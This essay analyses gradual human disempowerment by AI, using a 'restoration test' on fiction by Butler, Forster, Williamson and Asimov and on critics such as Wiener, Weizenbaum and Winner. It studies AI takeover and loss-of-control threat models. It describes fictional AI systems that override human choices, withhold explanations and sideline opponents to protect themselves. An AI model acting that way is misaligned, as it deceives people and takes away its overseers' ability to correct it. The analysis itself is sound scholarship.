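# Loss of human comprehension in gradual disempowerment scenarios

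## What gradual disempowerment is, and three roles that lost understanding can play

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without anyone seizing power, as AI systems take over work and decisions from people. A company replaces its analysts because a competitor did, or a ministry lets software draft its regulations because the drafts are good. Each choice may be sensible for whoever makes it, but the worry is that together they could leave people with little influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* and traced the loss of influence to economies, states and cultures that no longer need human participation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 post "What failure looks like" had already described a slow loss of control, driven by machines that pursue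 whatever people can measure.

Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI describes a sudden takeover, in which an AI system or a coordinated group of them becomes able to outmanoeuvre its overseers, perhaps after a period of deception, and then acts. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a single responsible system or a decisive moment, and it can happen while every AI system does what its owner asked. In a takeover, people don't understand what is happening because a system deceives them, so detecting the deception would help. In the gradual scenario, people may be unable to make sense of the records even if all of them are open to inspection.

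Handing decisions to machines is not in itself disempowerment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and has no realistic means of regaining it. They also hold that people can have meaningful agency without understanding every component of the infrastructure they depend on. That seems right, and it means that lost understanding alone does not prove disempowerment. A citizen who cannot explain how the power grid balances its load has lost little of political importance, as long as institutions in which she has a say can still change the grid's rules.

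Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes that disempowerment would proceed so smoothly, objecting that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He considers the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms accumulate until they cause a collapse. In both, he argues, society drifts towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which fits badly with the history of technology. He adds that people act on their own reading of a situation, correct or not. In a bank run, for example, depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. If resistance works the same way, people could push back hard against an AI-run economy that they do not understand at all, though it is less clear that they would do so in a useful way.

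### Structural risk

Gradual disempowerment is one of the dangers that researchers call structural, meaning that they arise from incentives and circumstances and don't require an accident or a malicious actor. The term "structural" goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses it unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both categories look only at the last step of a long causal chain. Their example is the First World War, which Europe's railways helped to bring on according to one prominent reading that historians still debate. On this reading, the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

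On this view, a risk is structural if changing the behaviour of any one person or organisation would leave the level of risk roughly the same. The analogy offered is an avalanche, after which it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still uses the category in much the same sense, for harms that no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented.

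A harm can have structural causes even when particular people are at fault. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own cases doesn't fit that reading neatly. An Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering whether to cut their unit. The engineers made a bad decision, but anyone who replaced them would have worked under the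 same pressure.

A structural trap does not require ignorance either. A general staff in 1914 could understand its timetables perfectly and still face the same choice between mobilising early and mobilising late. A firm that keeps its analysts while its rivals automate may see exactly where the industry is heading. In principle, the structural part of gradual disempowerment could happen from start to finish with everyone well informed, so anyone who claims that lost understanding plays a large part in it needs to argue for that. There is also little current evidence of structural risks materialising. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that AI systems can use to take actions, described the structural risks of such agents as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised.

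### What there is to understand

Comprehension, or understanding, here means people's ability to tell what a system is doing, why, and whether the result is good for them, so a warning that people will "stop understanding AI" can mean different things.

People may lose understanding of a single AI system, such as why a model turned down a particular loan application. They may lose understanding of the societal system built from many AI systems, such as why credit has dried up across a region where forty lenders' models respond to one another's prices. Or they may lose understanding of the outcome, such as whether the people of that region are better or worse off than they would otherwise be. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Engineers could have a complete account of each of the forty models and still fail to predict what they do together. A borrower can know that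 she is worse off without being able to explain her lender's decision or the regional credit shortage.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that most work on AI safety deals with the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system. Interpretability research tries to give people insight into how a model arrives at its behaviour, but even a perfect explanation of one agent would not explain the wider societal system. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one anonymous participant who suspects that people will lose track of "the complex system of the millions of autonomous AI agents running around", with patterns of behaviour that nobody foresaw or intended. This is one participant's view, not a finding of the survey.

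The word "lose" is also ambiguous. Understanding declines in absolute terms when people know less than they did before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a decline of this sort as enfeeblement, the gradual erosion of human capabilities and agency through overdependence on AI. A radiologist who can no longer read scans after letting software do it for ten years would be an example. The decline is only relative if people know as much as before, or more, but the amount there is to understand grows faster. The anonymous expert's scenario of millions of agents is an example of relative decline, since nobody in it has forgotten anything.

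Scenarios of gradual disempowerment often mean the relative decline, even where their language suggests forgetting, and the difference matters for remedies. Practice and schooling can repair an absolute decline. Against a relative one they help only if people learn faster than the system grows, so the alternatives are to keep the system simple enough to follow or to trust some tool that explains it. (Kulveit and colleagues also speak of relative and absolute disempowerment, but they are measuring influence and resources. In their relative case people stay prosperous while their share of the decisions shrinks, and in their absolute case people struggle to meet basic needs.)

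Nearly every part of a modern economy has had somebody who understood it, and whom other people could ask, hire or put under oath. This understanding can be lost even though, as a sceptic might point out, no individual has ever understood the whole economy. Relative decline becomes serious when this scattered knowledge disappears, which can happen long after the average person has stopped understanding how the economy works.

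### Cause, symptom or point of no return

Leverage is the power people have because a system needs their work, taxes, spending, consent or obedience. Workers use it when they strike, and soldiers use it when they refuse an order. In gradual disempowerment scenarios, people usually lose both leverage and comprehension, but the scenarios differ in how they connect the two losses.

Lost understanding is a cause of disempowerment if preventing it would have preserved control. This would be the case if voters would have reined in a set of automated agencies had they understood what the agencies were doing. It is a symptom if it follows from displacement and restoring it would change nothing. For example, people who no longer work in shipping stop understanding it, and teaching them about it would not give them back their influence over it. Lost understanding marks a point of no return if people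 could correct the system's course before they stopped understanding it but cannot do so afterwards. This could happen without any visible change, such as when the last person able to check a system's reports retires.

Claims about a point of no return need the most evidence. To establish that a loss is irreversible, one has to explain why realistic means of restoration would stay unavailable. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a low estimated chance of recovery does not establish this. Dependence or a temporary interruption of control is not enough either.

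Lost understanding can play more than one role in the same scenario. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain that begins when institutions treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more to AI. Delegation then atrophies human capacity, the atrophy makes it impossible for people to contest decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible. Lost capacity, which includes understanding, first appears as an effect of delegation. It resembles a symptom but doesn't meet the definition, because people who regained the capacity could contest decisions again. Later in the chain it acts as a cause and then marks the point of no return. Each link can also be doubted separately. For example, legislators who have forgotten how to write a budget may still be able to vote one down.

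### The restoration test

The restoration test is a thought experiment that helps tell these cases apart. We start at the stage of a scenario where people have lost control, and ask whether they would regain it if they got back their understanding but not their leverage. We then return to the same stage and ask whether they would regain control if they got back their leverage but not their understanding.

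The reason for separating comprehension from leverage comes from a general account of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that this requires a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, an idea from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heater. Decisions depend on a good model of the surroundings, because without one it is impossible to predict what an intervention will do. The intervention also has to be strong enough. A heater too weak for a blizzard leaves the room cold, however accurate the thermometer. Comprehension corresponds roughly to the sensing and the model, and leverage to the intervention. Either can fail, and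 restoring them one at a time shows where the failure was.

In a hypothetical town of 20,000 people, the council has handed the waterworks to a contractor whose software sets the chemical doses, schedules repairs and orders supplies from other firms' software. The town's engineers have retired. A regional fund pays the contractor, so residents cannot withhold money, and the contract has no exit clause. To cut costs, the software has lowered the dose of the chemical that keeps old pipes from corroding, so lead that nobody can see or taste is slowly getting into the water.

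Suppose every household now receives a full explanation it can follow, covering the doses, the reason for the cut, the lead readings, and what those readings mean for a child. The residents now understand the software, the network of suppliers, and the harm. They still cannot dismiss the contractor, and the contractor needs nothing from them, so the lead stays. Some families buy filters, which protect those who can afford them but don't change the waterworks. In a real town, the explanations might lead to a lawsuit or an election upset that forces a repair. In that case, the residents had leverage all along and lacked only the knowledge to use it, so the missing understanding was the obstacle.

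In another version of the example, the residents get no explanations but can dismiss the contractor at thirty days' notice and replace it with a competitor. One summer the water runs brown with rust, which is unpleasant but mostly harmless, and they sack the contractor. The successor clears up the rust, lets lead levels rise further, and wins a renewal. The residents have a great deal of power over who runs the waterworks, but they don't have control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because the water would become safe only by luck.

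So neither restoration is enough, but restoring the power to dismiss the contractor is more useful. Residents with that power can also make the contract depend on monthly tests by an independent laboratory. They can then learn whether the water is safe, which is all they need to know, without learning how the dosing software works. This works only if they can hire somebody competent and independent. If every laboratory in the region relies on the contractor's software, and no chemist remains who could check a sample by hand, residents can no longer use their power over the contractor to find out whether the water is safe. The point of no return in this story is probably the loss of independent testing across the region, well outside the town.

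The test has four possible results. If restoring understanding alone brings back control, its absence was the obstacle. If restoring leverage alone does, lost understanding was a symptom. If both are needed, as in the town, a remedy that supplies only one will not be enough. If people have both and still can't regain control, the point of no return has passed.

The test shows what people lack now, but not how they came to lack it. The council may have signed the contract because nobody left on its staff could judge what was in it. In that case, lost understanding caused the loss of control, since an engineer on staff would have prevented the signature, but giving people explanations today would still change nothing. Whether the signature was also a point of no return depends on facts outside the contract, such as whether a legislature could void it.

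## 1863 to 1950: fiction about machines nobody understands

Between 1863 and 1950, Samuel Butler, E. M. Forster, Jack Williamson and Isaac Asimov each imagined people losing control to their machines, and each gave a different reason for it. Butler's and Williamson's characters lose control even though they understand well enough what the machines are doing. In Forster's and Asimov's stories, nobody can follow the machinery as a whole, and much of the plot depends on that. The four writers describe distinct possibilities in enough detail to apply the restoration test, which means imagining that people regain their understanding but not their leverage, and then their leverage but not their understanding. These works are not evidence of how a real society would fare, because an author decides what the machines in a story can do.

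### Losing control with the facts in plain view

Butler was an English writer living in New Zealand. According to the chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived there. He then applied evolution to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a half-joking letter that the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed in June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius.

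In the letter, machines evolve as animals do, but through their usefulness to people instead of natural selection. The watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day make such clocks extinct. People keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, so Butler expects machines to become supreme and people to occupy the position that horses and dogs do now. He thinks the machines will treat people kindly because they will need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. People will serve because it is their "business and interest" to do so, and Butler writes that every day more people are already spending their lives tending machines.

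Butler does not attribute this to human ignorance of the machines. He writes that the people who repair them will be "thoroughly acquainted with their constitutions". The only ignorance he mentions is his own, when he regrets knowing too little natural history and engineering to classify machines into genera and species.

More understanding would therefore not help Butler's people. Yet they seem to have leverage, since the machines would fare terribly if mankind disappeared. Butler himself concludes that if they still can't regain control, they have passed the point of no return. He calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if anyone thinks this impossible, that proves the servitude has already begun.

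That argument overlooks partial measures. A country that would starve without its ploughs might still give up some other machine, or decline to build the next one. But Butler is right that people may be unable to use their leverage over a system if a stoppage would hurt them as much as it hurts the system. He also sees that they could lose this leverage altogether, because machines depend on people only until machines can reproduce without help. He expects people to work towards that because it is in their own interest.

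Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and his preface to a later edition says he wrote his 1863 letter before any other part of the book. In the novel, a treatise called the "Book of the Machines" persuades the people of an imaginary country that machines will otherwise supplant them, and they destroy their more advanced machinery. Understanding matters here, because the Erewhonians see where things are heading while they can still give up the machines, but it has little to do with knowing how a steam engine works.

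In Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), the machines no longer need people. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town, where a rival opens a shop offering sleek black "humanoids". These are controlled by a single brain on a distant planet and follow a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They are open about their plans. On its first visit to Underhill's office, a humanoid asks him to sign over his business in exchange for its service, and calls the signature a legal formality. When he refuses, it tells him, "You have no choice, really."

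Over the next day Underhill learns that his refusal makes little difference, mostly because other people make choices that suit them. One of his salesmen quits because he has acquired a humanoid that says he doesn't have to work any more. A customer wants a refund on an android that works as guaranteed, because she has seen something better. The bank, which holds a large deposit from the humanoids, won't lend him any more money. Two humanoids deliver his next shipment of androids, because the trucking company has already signed itself over to them. He drives home in a rage, through cross traffic, and the officer who comes after him is also a humanoid. It explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings, and that police won't be needed once every person is under complete supervision.

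Underhill has never heard of the physics that powers the humanoids, but he knows what rule they follow, what they are doing to the town and what he will lose. Most people know less about a technology that puts them out of business. His lodger, Sledge, knows the physics as well. Sledge invented the humanoids and has been running from them for nearly fifty years, but the weapon he builds to destroy their central brain fails. In the radio version, the humanoids lobotomise anyone who won't submit, according to the summary in Tangent Online's *Dimension X*.

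No explanation could help Underhill, since even the engineer who designed the system can't stop it. Leverage would help him a great deal. If the humanoids needed his labour, his money or a signature he was free to withhold, he would know at once how to use that need. Of the four authors, Williamson makes the loss of control depend most completely on the loss of leverage. His story is only partly one of gradual disempowerment, because the town gives in within days and a single system with a single directive is responsible, as in a takeover. Like the gradual scenario, though, it proceeds through a series of free trials and sensible purchases, which leave the people who refuse with nobody to bargain with.

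### Machines that nobody can check

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes people who live underground in identical six-sided rooms and press buttons for food, music, baths and conversation. They look up which button to press in a book. People still work on the Machine, but they specialise, and the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. The original designers left full directions, but their successors have each mastered only a portion. By the time of the story there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole".

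A modern economy also runs on knowledge scattered among many people, and Forster's Machine runs well this way for a long time. Its Mending Apparatus finds and repairs faults by itself, so nobody has to combine what different people know about the Machine. The scattering of knowledge becomes dangerous only when the Apparatus breaks down.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), the first signs of the Machine's breakdown are trivial. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, hears gasping sighs in her favourite symphonies and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair "shortly". When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, she learns that complaints reach it only through the Mending Apparatus committee. She asks whether others have complained, but the committee refuses to answer. An answer might have helped her work out that the fault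 in her music was part of a general one. A friend of hers has been hearing a jarring noise and can't tell whether it is in the wall or in her own head.

Nobody repairs the faults, and people adapt to them. Vashti comes to hear the sighs as part of the melody. Others get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. Then one night, all over the world, the beds fail to appear, and people can't adapt to doing without sleep. They suspect a saboteur who wants to make himself king. The Committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. A famous lecturer urges everyone to wait patiently until it recovers.

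After that the light dims and the air turns foul. The inhabitants of Sumatra are belatedly asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France. Most people pray to their books of instructions. The communication system fails without warning, and the silence kills thousands who have lived with the Machine's hum since birth. The survivors fight and die in the tunnels as the light and air give out.

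These people need to understand the Machine to survive. If the people on the committees suddenly understood all of it on the night the beds fail, they could probably mend it, because they have the directions and are responsible for the work. If the public instead gained the power to dismiss the Committee, it could only appoint another that understood the Machine no better.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", it is unclear whether understanding the Machine would give people control of it. Vashti's son Kuno complains that "we cannot make it do our will now" years before the first fault. Even the Central Committee doesn't direct the Machine. It announces changes that, according to Forster, it caused no more than kings caused wars. One of these is the abolition of respirators, without which nobody can visit the surface. A few lecturers complain at first, but most people accept it quietly.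 Almost everyone comes to worship the Machine. There was once a Great Rebellion, and the bones of the rebels lie around the exits. Kuno recognises the signs of failure early and warns his mother, who laughs at him. People who grew up in this society and then learned to repair the Machine might well restore it to exactly what it was.

It is hard to tell when the Machine in Forster's story can no longer be saved. That point may already have passed when the last of its designers died, while everything still worked and nobody had reason to notice. By the time people look for someone who understands the Machine, there may be too little air left for anyone to learn how it works.

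Asimov's machines, by contrast, run well, and his characters have to decide whether that is good enough. Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* presents Williamson's story as an example of science fiction writers commenting on one another's work. The humanoids' motto is close to the First Law in Asimov's robot stories, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), puts four machines that obey this law in charge of the world economy, one for each region of the Earth. Under their direction, war, famine and unemployment have disappeared.

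Then small errors turn up. A steel company produces twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, a mercury mine in Spain underproduces and a food plant in China lays off workers. None of this is serious in itself, and the official responsible for the Eastern Region isn't worried. Waste there has risen from about 0.001 per cent of turnover to just under 0.1 per cent, which he puts down to the industry's growth. But his experts have told Stephen Byerley, who as Co-ordinator holds the highest office in the world, that the Machines cannot make mistakes.

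He asks for an inspection and learns that no human could carry one out. Mathematicians spent years designing a robot brain, used it to help design a more complicated one, and reached the Machines after ten such steps. So he has his staff ask a Machine about the surplus steel, and it replies that "the matter admits of no explanation."

Byerley considers whether false data caused the failures, but a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data. It would give no answer if told to plan on an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. The remaining explanation is that people are disobeying the Machines. Byerley discovers that several of the people involved in the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking instructions from a Machine. He concludes that they are ignoring its answers to discredit it, and he plans to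 outlaw the Society.

Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on robot behaviour, tells him that disobedience can't explain the errors, because a Machine records how far each executive departs from its instructions and adjusts the next set to compensate. If the results are still wrong, the Machine must intend them to be. She reasons that the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and its most likely cause would be the destruction of the Machines, so they protect themselves by gently removing their opponents from important positions. One member of the Society loses his iodine plant because the Machine allows a more efficient competitor into the same city without warning him, and he then gets a job with the competitor. If Calvin is right, the canal engineer was telling the truth when he insisted that the Machine's answer was different the first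 time he asked.

Byerley is horrified that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of climate, war, and economic and social forces they did not understand. Now, she says, the Machines understand those forces and work for humanity's good. She adds that nobody knows what that good consists of, and that the Machines have far more information for judging it than any person.

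Calvin's comparison with the past is weaker than she makes it sound, because the Machines identify the people who object to them and arrange for them to lose their jobs, which a drought can't do. Her optimism also depends on the First Law having survived ten rounds of design that nobody can check. A Machine that acted only to preserve itself would remove the same opponents and use the same words to avoid explaining itself. Calvin calls her theory a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots, and the story offers no way to test it.

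Byerley seems to need to regain both his understanding and his power to act. He holds a powerful office, but because he misunderstands the situation, he plans to use it to ban the Society, which would finish the Machines' work for them. Once Calvin explains what is happening, he has no way to act on what he knows, since she expects the Machines to deal with any resistance as they have dealt with the Society. Understanding may still be more useful than she allows. She thinks the Machines keep their purposes secret partly because people would fight the changes if they knew, and the Machines would have little reason to hide anything from people who could do nothing about it. The head of the Tropic Region also says that his people could manage without their Machine if they had to, though perhaps not as well or as quickly.

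## 1960 to 2000: critics of computing and the fear of drifting into dependence

Ten years after Asimov's story about Machines that no human could inspect, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that people could lose control even of a machine they could understand. He had been warning about automation for more than a decade. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine produces only what people have put into it, so they can always step in and change its course. He complained that people had used this belief to laugh off Samuel Butler's predictions.

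### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to comprehend every part of any machine they build. But a fast machine can finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, and by then criticism is useless. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though he understands cars and has a working brake. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

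Wiener thought that machines that learn made this worse. An IBM checkers program reviewed its past games and changed the weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. He still knew its learning rule, but he no longer had what Wiener called an effective understanding of how it reached its conclusions.

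Wiener compared the owner of such a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who falls over because he can't sense his body's position. The owner can switch the machine off, but doesn't know when he should. He may need to know very little to fix this. The bottle manufacturer doesn't have to learn how the program schedules his furnaces if he has a weekly count of unsold bottles, or an automatic rule that stops production when the warehouse is full. Such measures work for dangers somebody has foreseen. Wiener also worried about unforeseen ones, and advised people to be quite sure, before starting a machine that nobody can interrupt in time, that its purpose is the one they really want.

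Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, in September 1960. In the excerpts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argues that, barring the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

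Samuel's argument is a reasonable reply to the fear that machines will want to rule, and Wiener had invited it by comparing machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters. But it doesn't answer the point about speed. The car that hits the wall has no will, and the bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what its program specifies. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky identified another weakness, in a passage quoted by the political theorist Langdon Winner (Winner, 1977, *Autonomous Technology*). Minsky agreed that computers do only what people instruct them to do, but said this doesn't mean the programmer knows what will happen as a result.

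Samuel held to his position. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later, he drafted comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, in which he described Wiener's later view of automation as "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). But he also endorsed Wiener's 1952 claim that the danger of computers lies in their embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings". The bottle factory is a good example of a machine embodying its owner's shortcomings, so the two men probably agreed more than the word "refutation" suggests.

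Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* also treats Wiener as a prophet whose prophecies failed. That counts against his sense of urgency more than against his claim about what happens if a machine with the wrong purpose acts quickly and irreversibly. Wiener didn't regard disaster as inevitable. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that machines might get the upper hand if people weren't realistic about them, and called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

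### Programs that nobody dares to change

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that even a slow program can be impossible to understand. Teams of programmers build large systems over many years, patching the work of earlier colleagues. By the time an institution relies on such a system, most of its programmers have left, and no person or small group can explain how it works.

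Weizenbaum concluded from this that nobody can state the rules by which the institution now makes its decisions, and that nobody can safely change them, because any substantial modification might break the whole system beyond repair. People can therefore only add to the system. As they do, they rely on it more, and its output gains authority because everyone uses it.

The blog post *The nerd is the enemy of civilisation* quotes another passage from the book, about a programmer whose computer centre depends on him because only he understands his undocumented programs. This knowledge gives him a good deal of leverage. When he leaves, the centre still depends on the programs but has nobody to ask about them or bargain with.

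In the institutions Weizenbaum described, people don't understand even in general how their computer systems work. This is a deeper ignorance than being unable to explain one result. A University of St Andrews lecture slide on his views, *What computers shouldn't do*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Someone may know how Deep Blue works but not why it made a particular move.

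Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, adds that it makes no sense to call a system incomprehensible without specifying to whom and for what purpose. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Clerks who are comfortable with the system may not realize that anything is wrong. Rosenberg observes that users often have to choose between doing the computer's work themselves and accepting its output uncritically, and at that point reliance becomes unjustified trust.

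Suppose a welfare office pays benefits with a program that has thirty years of patches in it, and one of them wrongly cuts off widows who move house. If the staff understood the program, they could correct the faulty rule without disturbing the rest, since they already have the authority to do so. If they gained more authority but no understanding, they could scrap the program, but then they would have no way of paying anyone next month. In this case, lost understanding is the obstacle to control. The office could still regain control by writing a new program from the published law and running the two side by side for a year, but that would be slow and expensive, and the office might put it off indefinitely.

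Weizenbaum (1972) was also concerned about blame. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, an article for *Science*, he wrote that responsibility for the machine's output "has altogether evaporated" (quoted in Rosenberg). If nobody is responsible for a decision and nobody knows the theory behind it, a person harmed by it has no basis for challenging it.

People can also exploit this lack of understanding. In his book, Weizenbaum recalled the secret American bombing of Cambodia, during which Pentagon computers turned genuine reports of air strikes into false ones. When this came out, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regretted that "we had to become slaves to these damned computers". But somebody had arranged for the computers to falsify the reports. When an official claims that nobody understands a system any more, it is therefore worth checking who benefits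 from the claim.

### Knowing less of a larger world

Weizenbaum wrote about individual systems, while Winner applied a similar argument to the whole of society. Winner's argument rests on the claim that people understand a smaller share of the technology they depend on, not that they know less than before. Each specialist understands one part of it and has to trust other specialists for the rest, so nobody can explain the whole. Without an adequate picture of the whole, people can't steer it towards aims they have chosen together, and its own inertia determines its direction.

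Electronics makes this harder to notice. Winner distinguished the manifest complexity of a society with many interlocking parts from the concealed complexity of a computer that has absorbed some of those parts. When clerks handled banking and travel reservations on paper, somebody had to attend to every connection between steps. Once a machine makes those connections, nobody needs to know about them, and some of the knowledge once scattered among many people may no longer be in anyone's head.

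Winner considered the objection that none of this matters. A person can use a garbage disposal without understanding electricity or plumbing, which leaves her free to do other things. Winner replied that such people are busy but passive, because they have almost no influence over how others design and run the systems they use. That may well be true, but it is an odd defence of his argument about knowledge, because the people he describes mostly lack influence. A customer who studied electrical engineering for five years would have no more influence over the power company than before.

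The political scientist Charles Lindblom raised a more serious objection, arguing that a complex society can run well without anyone understanding it as a whole. Agencies and interest groups make small changes, bargain with one another and correct mistakes as they appear. If each important interest has a watchdog, the result may take account of more values than any central plan could. Winner asked what guarantees that these adjustments add up to something good, and pointed to modern cities, where improvements had produced about as much disorder as benefit. He suspected that the process might fail above some level of complexity or speed of change, but didn't say what level.

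Lindblom's theory makes the dispute easier to settle in particular cases, because it holds only if watchdogs can recognise damage to their own interests and are strong enough to make others bargain. As long as both conditions are met, nobody needs to understand the whole system. A tenants' association can fight a motorway through its neighbourhood without a theory of how the city works. If the damage becomes too diffuse for any watchdog to notice, or the watchdogs lose their bargaining power, nothing is left to correct the mistakes.

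Winner also doubted that new intellectual tools would restore the overview. He had looked at systems theory, artificial intelligence and several others, and found none that did. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had hoped that a general theory of systems would reunite the sciences, but later complained that it had become one more academic specialty. Winner was judging the tools of the 1970s, so his conclusion doesn't show that no such tool is possible.

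His evidence that complexity leads to a loss of agency comes largely from war. In the summer of 1966, the Institute for Defense Analyses studied the American bombing of North Vietnam and concluded that it had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. Intelligence reports had carefully tabulated the physical, economic and military damage but hadn't connected it to the enemy's ability and will to fight, so the military knew almost nothing about whether the bombing was working. It's less clear that this ignorance kept the bombing going, because the analysts found out the truth within months and told the government, which went on bombing until 1968. The same report proposed an electronic barrier across the demilitarised zone, which the Americans would improve each time the North Vietnamese overcame it.

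Winner's other main case is from 1 August 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm had ordered a general mobilisation, but then learned that Britain might keep France neutral, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to call off the attack in the west. Moltke answered that this was impossible, because the arrangements had taken a year to complete and nobody could change them now. Each army corps needed 140 trains, and as many again for its supplies.

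Winner adds that, according to the historian Barbara Tuchman, there is evidence that the plan could have been halted. If so, the railway timetables of 1914 were not the structural trap that the story suggests. In that case, the Kaiser had both the authority and a practical way to stop the attack, and lost control because he didn't know enough to tell that Moltke was wrong. A second railway expert might have been enough to tell him so, without the Kaiser having to master the timetables himself.

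Complexity also makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible. At Lieutenant William Calley's trial for the massacre of civilians at My Lai, his defence presented him as a small part of the army's huge organization. His superiors pleaded ignorance of what was happening in the field. Winner remarked that people used both closeness to the deed and distance from it as excuses. He thought this was dangerous because the prospect of blame restrains people, and because officials learn to make sure in advance that they won't know.

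### The drift passage

The best-known version of the argument is in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. He offered to stop if a major newspaper printed the manifesto, and The Washington Post did so in September 1995.

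The inventor Ray Kurzweil reproduced several paragraphs of Kaczynski's manifesto in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where readers learn who wrote them only after turning the page. He wanted to confront the strongest case against the future he was predicting. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage there and quoted it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for *Wired* in April 2000. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he might easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage and thought that calling its author a Luddite did not answer it. Most of the reasoning can also be found in Wiener, Weizenbaum or Winner, none of whom advocated killing.

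In the passage, machines make better decisions than people, so people let them make more and more decisions, without choosing to hand over power and without the machines trying to seize it. Meanwhile, society and its problems become so complicated that people can no longer intelligently make the decisions that keep the system running. At that stage, Kaczynski wrote, the machines are in effective control. People can't turn them off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

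Complexity alone takes away very little human control, although Kaczynski dates the loss of control to the moment when decisions become too complex. Most people can't match a chess computer's moves, but anyone can unplug it. Dependence can also arise without complexity. Suppose software checks a country's fifty million daily payments by a few simple rules. Any bank clerk can understand the rules, but there aren't enough clerks to apply them, and without the checks nobody's wages would arrive. Switching off the software would be ruinous even though people fully understand it.

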